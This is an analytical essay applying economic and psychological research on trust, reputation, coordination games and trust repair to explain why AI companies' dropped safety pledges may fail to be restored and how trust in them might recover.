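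Learners who use Bayes' rule are not too pessimistic on average, but Denrell proved that most of them still underestimate the average payoff when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed. This bias fades as evidence accumulates, so a government that underestimates a company and deals with it less should eventually correct its mistake, but one that stops dealing with it completely may never do so.

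Stopping may also destroy knowledge. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who gets more precise information about later opportunities each time they accept one, but whose information returns to a baseline after a single rejection. Similarly, a government office that stops receiving a company's test results might lose the staff who know how to interpret them.

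In AI, the hot stove effect should be weakest for public documents. Anthropic has promised to publish its Risk Reports whether or not critics trust the company, so even critics who distrust it will keep getting evidence. Confidential exchanges are more vulnerable, because either side can end them. Withdrawing a pledge also cuts off evidence. Anthropic has dropped its old pause commitment, so nobody can learn whether the company would have kept it.

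### How distrust outlives the offenders

Distrust can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993, published in a journal in 1996), Tirole explained how one bad period can permanently damage a group's reputation, using corruption as his main example.

In Tirole's model, each member of a group meets a new partner each period. The partner either trusts the member with a valuable task or assigns a lesser one, where cheating does less harm. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists, who cheat only when they gain from it. Partners sometimes discover that a member has cheated before, but often they don't, and they can't tell how long anyone has been in the group. In normal times, opportunists stay honest because partners don't give the valuable task to a member they know has cheated.

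Now suppose that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist cheats, and then everything returns to normal.

1. The opportunists who cheated now have a stain on their record that may come to light at any time. They have less to lose, so they keep cheating.
2. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but partners can't distinguish them from old cheats whom nobody has caught. Partners therefore distrust everyone for at least some number of periods, which Tirole calls *T*.
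3. Honesty earns a newcomer nothing until that wait ends. If the wait is long enough, newcomers do better by cheating.
4. As the original offenders leave, stained newcomers replace them. The next newcomers face the same wait and make the same choice.

This example of the third step uses invented numbers. Suppose cheating gains 1 unit per period, and a stained record means losing an average of 2 units in every later period when partners would otherwise trust. Each period counts for 80% of the one before, partly because members may leave. In normal times honesty is the better choice, because the 2 units lost next period are worth 1.6 today, more than the 1 unit gained by cheating.

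Suppose newcomers must wait five periods for trust after the bad period. Cheating throughout the wait is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.36 units. The trust they could earn by being honest is worth at most 3.28 from the sixth period onward, so they cheat. With a four-period wait, cheating would be worth 2.95 and honesty at most 4.10, so cheating would no longer be certain.

Tirole calls this persistence hysteresis. The corruption never ends, even though the temptation lasted only one period. A one-period crackdown doesn't end it, because partners need a longer run of good behaviour before they trust anyone. He called this an example, though, and had no general proof that corruption rises more easily than it falls.

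This model fits the AI industry poorly in one important respect. Collective reputation matters only when individual records are hard to see, and in the model nobody can tell a newcomer from a veteran. There are few leading AI companies, and anyone can look up when each was founded and what it has published, so people have little reason to blame a new company for Google's or Anthropic's revisions.

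The model fits better where conduct is hidden, as with security and internal testing. If one company turned out to have lied about its security, people would have some reason to doubt the others. Legislators may also have to judge the industry as a whole, because a law usually covers careful and careless companies alike. A careful company then gains less from its good record, which puts it in a similar position to Tirole's newcomers.

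Tirole also applied the theory to a single firm, whose customers see the average quality of its products but not who made them. Workers who cut corners during a period of lax management keep doing so afterward. The firm may be able to recover its reputation only by replacing its whole workforce, including the honest workers. AI companies resemble this firm when employees vouch for them in private. People who feel misled by what Anthropic's staff told them about its pause commitment may discount assurances from new employees who had no part in it. The comparison is weaker for major decisions because a few well-known executives and directors make them, and replacing those people might be enough to recover the company's reputation.

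### Does bad news weigh more in practice?

The best-known evidence comes from research on nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes how Slovic and his colleagues showed people 45 positive or negative statements about the management of a nuclear plant, for example that the plant kept good records or, conversely, that its records were poor. The negative statements lowered trust more than the positive ones raised it.

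Slovic suggested that people notice bad events more and find reports of them more credible. But Bayes' rule would predict the same result. Someone who expects even a badly run plant to keep decent records will learn much more from hearing that this one doesn't than from hearing that it does. We therefore can't tell from his data how much of the asymmetry is bias. The data also measure only the immediate effect of each piece of news, not whether trust recovers later.

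Later studies have mostly found the asymmetry, but with exceptions. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found it in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, but people already inclined to accept the technology reacted less negatively to bad news. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also suggest that initial trust matters as well as the type of news. A breach by an AI company may therefore confirm its critics' view but have little effect on its supporters.

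Eiser and White report that news about a policy affects trust more than news about a single event, whether it raises or lowers trust. They conclude that trust is easier to improve than most people think.

*Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023) tested whether experience matters more than description. Chinese students could take a safe ¥10 or let a partner choose whether to give them ¥15 or ¥8. The students didn't know that the partners were simulated. After one round, a bad experience lowered willingness to take the risk by 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, while a good one raised it by only 0.4. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.050). There was no significant asymmetry when a lottery made the choice, or in a second study where students read descriptions instead. So the asymmetry may be strongest among people who dealt with a company themselves and felt betrayed.

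British opinion on biotechnology is a good counterexample to slow recovery. In 1996 the government admitted that a fatal brain disease in humans might be linked to eating infected beef, and several scares about genetically modified crops followed. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, tracked confidence in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002. Negative coverage peaked in 1999 and then eased, so this case meets the first condition for a test of hysteresis. But the beef scandal may already have depressed the 1996 figure, which would make the recovery look more complete than it was.

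Surveys may also exaggerate lasting damage, because people can resume relying on something before they say they trust it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI system that made errors for a while. Once the errors stopped, the joint performance of the people and the AI returned to its old level, but the trust people reported did not.

### Why forgiveness can restore cooperation

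Game theorists have a more hopeful account. They often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, the prospect of future cooperation can give them a reason to cooperate now.

The simplest such strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players make mistakes. If Ann and Bob both use it and Ann defects by accident, Bob retaliates in the next round while Ann returns to cooperating. Ann then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern. A strategy called "grim" is worse, because it never cooperates again after a single defection.

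Generous tit-for-tat solves the problem by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, Ann's mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. The breach still does harm, but the players return to cooperating without an apology or new terms.

People behave somewhat like this. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players cooperated by paying to give their partner a benefit worth between 1.5 and 4 times what they paid. In most versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner had intended.

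When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two-thirds of the time. Many told the researchers they had assumed the defection was an error. Players tended to wait for a second or third defection before punishing. Few seem to have forgiven at random, as generous tit-for-tat does.

Players who had already begun to punish were less forgiving. In each round, they returned to cooperation 18% of the time when the benefit was twice the cost, and about a third of the time when it was higher. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at a twofold benefit, about half of players used some form of the grim strategy, usually one that tolerated one or two defections before defecting permanently. At a fourfold benefit, only a fifth used any form of grim. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, cooperation was not sustainable in theory, and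 always defecting earned the most.

Removing the errors made players less forgiving. At the fourfold benefit, they overlooked a first defection 42% of the time without errors, compared with 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues dispute which strategies the players were using and argue that one called "Payback", a relative of tit-for-tat, explains much of the data. That would change the estimated mix of strategies, but not how often players forgave.

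### Which outcome to expect

The two accounts differ mainly in whether each side keeps getting evidence about the other after trust fails. Players in the experiment could not leave a partner they distrusted, and they saw that partner's move in every round. A government or company usually can end the relationship, and then neither side sees whether the other has improved. Forgiveness should therefore work best where contact continues even without trust, for instance because a law requires it or an outside inspector keeps reporting.

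The cause of the breach also matters. A lenient player would overlook a breach as small as Anthropic's late safety tests. Dropping the pause commitment was a deliberate decision, so anyone who forgives it will need a reason other than accident, such as believing the promise was unworkable.

Even with a forgiving partner, cooperation has to be worth more than defecting. A company that expects a large commercial gain from abandoning its safeguards is more like the players with the 1.5-fold benefit, for whom forgiveness wasn't worthwhile. A reformed company's good conduct also has to earn trust soon enough to justify the effort. Tirole's newcomers gave up on honesty because the wait was too long, and a company that must pass six hard tests before anyone believes it could give up for the same reason.

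## Why might pledges stay down after the pressure that broke them eases?

Companies could fail to restore a dropped pledge even if they trust each other completely, because a pledge that is worth keeping while every rival keeps it may not be worth restoring when no rival has done so.

### Waiting for the others

Imagine several similar AI companies that have all pledged to test each new model for a month before releasing it. The delay costs each company *c* a year in lost business, and *c* rises when competition gets fiercer. In return, a company gets benefits worth 2 whatever its rivals do, because testing prevents some expensive accidents. It gets up to 6 more if its rivals also keep the pledge, because customers then treat testing as normal and avoid companies that skip it. If *s* is the share of rivals now keeping the pledge, a company keeps it when

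2 + 6*s* ≥ *c*

The pledge is worth 8 when every rival keeps it and 2 when none does. The table shows the cost rising from 5 to 9 and then falling again.

| Competitive cost | Rivals keeping the pledge | Worth of the pledge | What each company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 8 | Keeps it |
| 7 | All | 8 | Keeps it |
| 9 | All | 8 | Drops it |
| 7 | None | 2 | Stays out |
| 5 | None | 2 | Stays out |
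| 2 | None | 2 | Restores it |

When the cost returns to 5, competition is back to its original level, but the pledge is gone and will not return unaided until the cost falls to 2.

At a cost of 5, every company would gain 3 if they all restored the pledge, but a company that restored it alone would lose 3. Restoring it together would avoid that loss, and the pledge would then last because no company would gain by dropping out again. But a company will join only if it expects at least half of its rivals to follow through.

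Not every company has to move at first. If three of five companies restore the pledge together, each of the three sees two of its four rivals keeping it, so the pledge is worth exactly 5 to it, which is just enough. The other two companies see three rivals keeping the pledge, which makes it worth 6.5 to them, so they join as well. A temporary subsidy of 3 a year to each company would also work, and the government could withdraw it once they had all returned.

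### The cost of starting again

A company can leave a safety pledge broken after the pressure eases, even if it has no rivals. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) examines when a firm should enter or leave a market if doing so costs money it can't recover. The same reasoning applies to a safety programme that costs 10 a year to run and 20 to rebuild, when the interest rate is 10%.

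The company keeps the programme running as long as it is worth at least 10 a year. Once the company has closed it, reopening it would mean spending 20 on rebuilding. The interest on that is 2 a year, so the company restarts the programme only if it is worth at least 12 a year. If the programme's worth falls from 11 to 9, the company closes it and doesn't reopen it when its worth recovers to 11.

Uncertainty usually widens the gap, because a company that waits can learn more before it spends the money. Suppose the closed programme would now be worth 12.5 a year, but a court ruling next year will permanently change that to either 16 or 9, with equal odds. If the company rebuilds now, it gains 2.5 in the first year but has an even chance of wasting the 20 it spends on rebuilding. It does better to wait, even though 12.5 is above the threshold.

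Uncertainty also delays closure. Suppose a running programme is worth only 9.5 this year but has an even chance of being worth 13 next year. Keeping it open costs the company 0.5, which is worth paying to avoid the risk of having to spend 20 to rebuild it.

Dixit found a significant gap between the two thresholds even when the unrecoverable costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which analyses a broader class of cases, confirms that the gap tends to widen as those costs rise. But it shows that the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty the firm faces.

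The cost of rebuilding matters only for promises that need staff or equipment, since putting the words of a pledge back on a website costs almost nothing. OpenAI would have to recruit a new team to revive its Superalignment promise. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its pause commitment, so rebuilding costs would be a poor explanation if that commitment never returned.

The remedies differ too. A single grant of 20 would restart the safety programme when the programme is worth 11 a year. In the coordination model, a company that restored its pledge alone would need a grant of 3 every year until enough rivals joined it.

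### What changes in the meantime

After dropping a pledge, a company may release models it would have held back, sign contracts to deliver more, and raise money from investors who expect rapid growth. Restoring the pledge would then mean breaking contracts or disappointing investors. Suppose competition eases and the pledge's cost falls back to 5, but the new obligations add 4. The total is 9, so even a joint move would fail. Some of these changes are permanent, because nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Similarly, restoring a treaty doesn't by itself remove the weapons built after it ended.

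*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes a similar process among governments. Fear of falling behind draws investment into AI. As investors' stakes grow, they lobby more, which weakens regulation. Meanwhile, capable models spread to thousands of businesses, so regulators find it harder to know whom to regulate. The paper presents these causes in a diagram but doesn't measure how strong any of them is.

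If this mechanism is at work, the companies that made the most releases and signed the most contracts after dropping a pledge should be the slowest to restore it, and restoring it should get easier as their contracts expire. The delay counts as hysteresis only if dropping the pledge led to the new obligations. If a company would have signed the same contracts anyway, the delay comes from its being under more pressure than before.

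Dropping a pledge may also lead employees who cared about it to leave, and their replacements will have chosen to join a company without one. Executives who argued for dropping it may gain influence, especially if sales then rise. This resembles Blanchard and Summers' account of how workers who keep their jobs can prolong unemployment.

If a pledge returned after a change of leadership even though competition was no weaker, that would suggest this mechanism was at work. So would a pledge that returned at one company but not at a rival in the same market. Resignations alone are weak evidence. Jan Leike left OpenAI after his team had already struggled to get computing power, so the promise's failure was at least part of why he left. His departure could still have made the promise harder to revive.

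### Groups that lost cooperation and regained it

*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) tested a loop very similar to the one in the coordination model. In the experiment, 128 students played 60 rounds in groups of four and were not allowed to talk. Each round, every student chose high or low effort. At a cost setting of 0.5, high effort earned $3 if all four chose it but lost $1.50 if anyone did not. Low effort earned $0.75 regardless. Students learned whether the whole group had chosen high effort, but not who had chosen low effort.

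For half the groups, Romero gradually raised the cost from below 0 to above 1, where high effort could not be profitable, and then lowered it again. The other groups faced these changes in reverse order. The table shows how often all four members chose high effort at a cost of 0.5.

| | First time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises, then falls | 85% | 56% |
| Cost falls, then rises | 13% | 69% |

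The groups in the top row most closely resemble companies with a broken pledge. They cooperated less after the spike than before it, although the cost was the same. The evidence for that drop is fairly weak (p = 0.045). The groups still cooperated more than half the time without communicating, whereas in the simple model nobody would have resumed cooperating so early.

A history of cooperation may have helped. As the cost fell from its peak, groups that had cooperated earlier reached 0.5 at some point in 56% of cases, compared with 13% for groups that had not. However, the groups that had cooperated earlier had also had 26 more rounds of practice.

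*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) studied how to rescue groups that were already failing. In Barcelona and Cleveland, 58 groups of four students each acted as the employees of a firm whose output depended on its least hard-working member. Each employee chose between 0 and 40 hours of effort. In the first ten rounds, the bonus was so low that ten extra hours cost an employee 50 units and returned 60 if all three colleagues did the same. The extra effort was therefore worthwhile only if the employee was about 94% sure that each colleague would match it. By the tenth round, the minimum effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

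Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus in most firms. Of the 38 firms that were stuck at zero and got a higher bonus, 27 had risen above zero ten rounds later, and in 15 of those every employee was working the full 40 hours. Firms without a raise did not improve. Raising the bonus rate from 6 to 14 worked no better than raising it to 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the bonus mattered mainly as a signal to everyone to move at once. The companies in the coordination model lack such a signal.

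In ten firms, the bonus later returned to its original level. By then, effort was above zero in eight of them. Four of the eight ended up with the effort they had reached under the higher bonus, and the other four slipped back. Effort usually began to fall when one employee cut back and others copied, but firms recovered if the others held steady.

Brandts and Cooper found it easier, on the whole, to raise cooperation within firms than to lower it, which is evidence against the idea that cooperation is easier to lose than to rebuild. Leaving a firm stuck for ten more rounds only modestly weakened the effect of a bonus. However, most of these firms had never cooperated, so their members had no betrayal to forgive.

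### Would AI companies be as stuck?

The leading AI companies are few and can talk to each other, and both facts should make a broken pledge easier to rebuild. Brandts and Cooper cite earlier experiments in which all seven groups of 14 to 16 players fell to the lowest possible effort by the tenth round, while pairs almost always reached the highest. Romero describes another experiment in which groups of twelve never reached high effort if they started at that size, but could if they started small and added members gradually. By analogy, two or three leading companies might restore a pledge first and bring in the others later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests joint safety research as one way for the companies to avoid a race to the bottom.

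Talking helps companies coordinate because each can announce its plans before risking anything. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) found that messages from managers improved coordination more than higher bonuses did. AI executives already know each other, publish their safety policies, and in 2026 made public offers to slow down if others would. If the pressure eased and American companies still did not renew their pledges, a simple failure to coordinate would be an unconvincing explanation.

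It is more plausible between the United States and China. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights. They think a crisis could break the deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules. A crisis might work like the bonus in the experiment, by giving everyone a signal to move at the same time. But the bonus also paid people to cooperate, while a crisis might convince each country that it needs to get ahead.

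AI pledges also differ from the laboratory games because one company's failure usually doesn't ruin the benefits for everyone. Some Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a safety framework, but the others kept their frameworks. Anthropic's newer promise to match its competitors' safety is much closer to the games, since one competitor falling short is enough to cancel it. Two competitors might both meet the standard, but each additional competitor makes the condition harder to satisfy.

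### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma?

The more serious objection is that an AI company might gain a great deal by continuing to work while its rivals pause. The experiments leave out this temptation, because no student could gain by choosing low effort while the rest of the group chose high.

Suppose the coordination model is changed so that the benefit of up to 6 goes to every company, including those that skip testing, because rivals' tests prevent a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry. At a cost of 5, each company gains 3 if all of them keep the pledge. But a company that drops it while the others keep it gains 6, and if all drop it, each gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even if the companies restored the pledge together, each would be tempted to drop it again.

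Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would achieve nothing doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a "stag hunt", a game in which cooperating is best if others cooperate, because a company that cooperates alone loses in both. A better test is whether a company would keep the pledge if it were certain that its rivals would. The answer probably depends on the promise. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That is a modelling choice, but a sensible one. A company gains little by being the only one without a published safety framework, so if companies acted together, they might well restore a promise to publish. A promise to pause is more likely to need enforcement.

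*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) shows how safety can disappear even when everyone would be better off with it. In its model, development teams copy whichever strategy is earning more. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, safety is best for the group whenever the risk of a disaster is above 33%, but imitation leads most teams to abandon it unless the risk is above 78%. A joint promise to work safely would tend to unravel when the risk is between those two levels.

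However, people in such races do respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one, and players were more likely to switch to safety after a rival chose it. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so it needs repeating. The result suggests that many people will cooperate if the other side does, even when cheating gives them a short-term advantage.

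Repeated contact can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a coordination problem. In the version with a cost of 5, a company that secretly drops the pledge gains 3 a year until its rivals find out. If they then drop the pledge too, it loses 3 a year compared with continued cooperation. The company comes out ahead by cheating only if the time before discovery matters more to it than all the time afterwards. That could easily be true of a company that expects the race to be over in two years.

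Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out in detail for two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. What the firms do depends on the size of that risk:

- When it is low, both firms earn more by racing than by slowing down together, so neither wants a joint pledge.
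- In a middle range, racing and slowing down together are both stable.
- When it is high, slowing down together is stable but unrestrained racing is not.

The middle range is where a dropped pledge could stay down. Evenly matched firms there would both earn more if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to deter it. A joint slowdown would hold without an outside enforcer, because each firm knows the other would respond to cheating by racing again.

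That threat works in the middle range only if each firm can see quickly enough what the other is doing. When firms can hide their progress until they release a model, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is long enough, the joint slowdown fails. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if technology is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing even against a rival that would cooperate, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A joint move that would have restored a pledge soon after the companies dropped it could therefore fail a few years later if the gap has widened.

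## What do experiments on repairing trust show?

Researchers in psychology and management have tested how well apologies, penalties and outside checks repair trust. In most of their experiments, a stranger cheats or is accused of cheating, then tries to make amends. Trust often recovers substantially within an hour, but it recovers less if the stranger has lied.

"Repair" has a weak meaning in this research. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of studies, defines it as any rise above the level to which trust fell after the violation, and uses "complete repair" only for a return to the original level. A study can therefore report successful repair when trust is still well below where it started, which is the pattern hysteresis would produce.

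### A partner who cheats and then reforms

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and half, $9, in every round after that.

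Only the partner's messages varied. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note promising to return $12, and both promises were false. Before round 3, some participants received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how three of these messages changed the share of people who passed their money, compared with people who received no messages at all.

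| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise before round 3 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology before round 3 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Trust recovered when the partner had cheated without lying. The estimates imply that about 89% of these participants would pass their money in the long run, even though the partner had never said anything. After lies, the estimate is 52%, rising to 73% if the partner both makes a promise and apologizes.

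Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers" is a projection. When participants made their choice in round 6, they had seen the partner behave fairly only three times, and the long-run estimate has a standard error of 17 points, so the true long-run gap could be far smaller. The gap in round 6 is much firmer evidence. By then the partner had behaved in exactly the same way towards both groups, yet the people who had heard lies still trusted much less. The experiment lasted only seven rounds, so we can't tell whether they would have caught up later.

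The promise worked quickly although it cost the partner nothing. If the partner had lied, however, it raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points, instead of 58. The promise's effect on behaviour also faded, because people learned as much from a few fair rounds as they had from the promise. Its effect on ratings lasted longer. At the end of the game, participants whose partner had promised to reform and had not lied rated the partner's trustworthiness 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those who had heard nothing.

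The apology had no detectable effect. It expressed regret and admitted greed, but it didn't explain the behaviour, offer compensation or say that things would change. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that a fuller apology would have worked better.

Lying would also have earned less overall than cheating silently. Averaged over all the later messages, a partner who lied would have earned $3.57 more per round for the first two rounds, then $2.53 less per round for the next four, a net loss of about $3.

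Trust was easier to rebuild in this experiment than it usually is, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept their money. Participants who distrusted their partner therefore still got evidence about how the partner would behave.

### Apology or denial?

A violation of trust can reflect a lack of ability (a competence violation) or a lack of honesty or principle (an integrity violation). *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the type of violation changes what the violator should say. In the experiment, 200 business students watched a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. The recruiter mentions a rumour that the applicant once understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version she did so because she didn't know the tax rules, and in the other she did it on purpose.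 She then either apologises, accepting responsibility and saying it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Apology | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, no ruling | 4.56 | 4.22 |
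| Integrity, no ruling | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Competence, ruled guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Integrity, ruled guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Competence, ruled innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Integrity, ruled innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When there was no ruling, apology worked slightly better than denial for the competence violation. For the integrity violation, denial worked better by a little over half a standard deviation, and its advantage on ratings of her integrity was very large, at about 1.3 standard deviations.

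Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret single acts. Most of us assume that an able person sometimes fails but that an incompetent one can't succeed by luck at something hard, so one success is strong evidence of ability. We judge honesty differently. A dishonest person often behaves well, but an honest one is supposed never to cheat, so one dishonest act seems enough to show that someone is dishonest, and apologising removes any doubt that they did it.

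Repair was incomplete in both cases. In a pilot study, willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the competence accusation and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the integrity accusation. The best responses raised it to 4.56 and 4.45, respectively. The figures come from different groups of students, so the comparison is rough.

After the board found the job candidate guilty, apologising became the better response, even for deliberate fraud. Students were much more willing to hire her if she had apologised for the fraud than if she had falsely denied it, but they rated her integrity at about 2.7 in both cases.

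Later experiments have mostly confirmed that denial restores more trust than apology after an integrity violation. *Denials and apologies* reports the same result from two experiments with 465 participants. This also seems to hold for companies, since Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) found that a company accused of an integrity violation regained more trust by denying it, despite strong evidence of guilt. That finding conflicts with the hiring decisions in the table, so the advantage of denial is well supported when the facts are uncertain but disputed when they are clear.

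An AI company that rewrites a published policy can deny that the change was dishonest, but not that it happened, because anyone can compare the two texts. Some companies have instead said nothing, as OpenAI did about the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested silence in two countries and found it a poor response to both kinds of violation, because it neither contests guilt, as a denial would, nor signals reform, as an apology would.

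### Penalties and rules

We might expect violators to regain more trust by accepting a loss than through words alone. Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, ran four experiments on "penance", in which the violator accepts a loss, and "regulation", in which new rules make a repeat less likely. According to the University of Southern California's summary, *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), two experiments used a game in which one partner kept all the money that the pair had earned together. The other two concerned a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to give up his own dividends.

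Penance and regulation could both restore trust, but only to the extent that they convinced people the violator was sorry. Apologies worked the same way, and a convincing apology sometimes restored more trust than an offer of money or a call for regulation. People also learned more from signs of repentance after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity. So even a large penalty may do little to restore trust if it doesn't change anyone's view of the violator's character.

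This is why it matters who chooses the penalty. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, gave the example of Anthony Weiner, a congressman who resigned after a sexting scandal. Kim argued that the resignation could not restore trust because Weiner had plainly been forced into it, and that resigning freely would have been far more effective. Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021), in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, add that voluntary apology, compensation and structural change can also work by making the cause of the violation seem less likely to recur.

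For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a bond, which is money it deposits with a third party and loses if it breaks its word again. On this evidence, a bond should restore more trust if the company proposes it than if a regulator demands it, even for the same amount.

### When good conduct earns no credit

If a company behaves well while an inspector is watching, observers may credit the inspector rather than the company. Kim and colleagues note more generally that people discount honest behaviour when surveillance would have prevented dishonesty. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts hindered the growth of trust, because people attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract.

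The effect doesn't depend on bias. In the earlier example, the government can't tell reliable companies, which keep 95% of their hard promises, from unreliable ones, which keep 70%. Each kept promise raises the odds that a company is reliable by 36%. If inspections push the unreliable companies up to 94%, each kept promise raises those odds by only about 1%, so the government sees plenty of evidence of how companies behave but learns little about which ones are reliable.

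California law now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company's compliance is weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been in 2024. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews should be stronger evidence, since no law required it.

A government doesn't need to trust a company if it can trust the inspections, and for many purposes that is good enough. But it can then rely on the company only while the inspections continue.

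### From students to companies and governments

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, doubt that findings about two strangers carry over to organisations. In the laboratory the violator knows what happened and who did it, whereas blame in a company is usually shared. BP's 2005 refinery fire in Texas City at first looked like the fault of individual employees, but the official investigation found poor maintenance, lack of training and confused responsibilities. Experiments also tend to allow the violator a single response, such as an apology, while a company sends many signals through its managers, budgets, rules and public statements, and people notice when they conflict.

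Gillespie and Dietz therefore recommend that a company admit the failure at once, promise an investigation, and leave any detailed apology until it knows the causes. It should then put in controls that prevent a repeat and, separately, show positive evidence of competence, goodwill and honesty. They argue that neither step will work if another part of the organisation contradicts it. For instance, three months after Anthropic strengthened outside review, it narrowed the group of employees who are guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports. Gillespie and Dietz would expect the second change to undo some of the benefit of the first, especially among staff.

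Their argument is a theory based on earlier research and case studies, and it concerns employees' trust in their employer. In *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions*, Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015) later proposed a framework of six mechanisms for restoring trust and concluded that no single one can be relied on.

Companies and governments will probably recover trust more slowly than the students did. Schweitzer's participants could lose $6 in a round, and the researchers paid them for only one of the seven rounds. They had no shared history with the partner, no colleagues to answer to and no rival telling them that the partner would cheat again. An AI company's opponents, such as competitors, campaigners or politicians who want stricter laws, often have an interest in reminding people of a promise it broke.

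Other differences point towards faster recovery. The students could walk away with their $6, but a government may need a company's models and have few alternatives. It might therefore resume dealings long before it trusts the company, which would look like recovery from outside. Staff turnover can also help. The Biden officials who received the White House promises had left office by January 2025, and their successors had received no promises of their own to feel betrayed about. A company that replaces the executives responsible for a breach can claim a fresh start too, although it loses the people whose personal word its partners relied on.

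The effect of a long relationship is harder to predict. Some theorists expect a betrayal to hurt more in a well-established relationship, but Vogt, Watabe and Komiya (2014), in *When Trust Backfires*, found that the effect depends on how much people trusted at the beginning. Those who started with low trust tolerated early defections more than late ones, while those who started with high trust tolerated late defections more than early ones. If that applies here, the people who trusted a company most in 2023 might be the most willing to forgive it in 2026, and its early sceptics the least willing.

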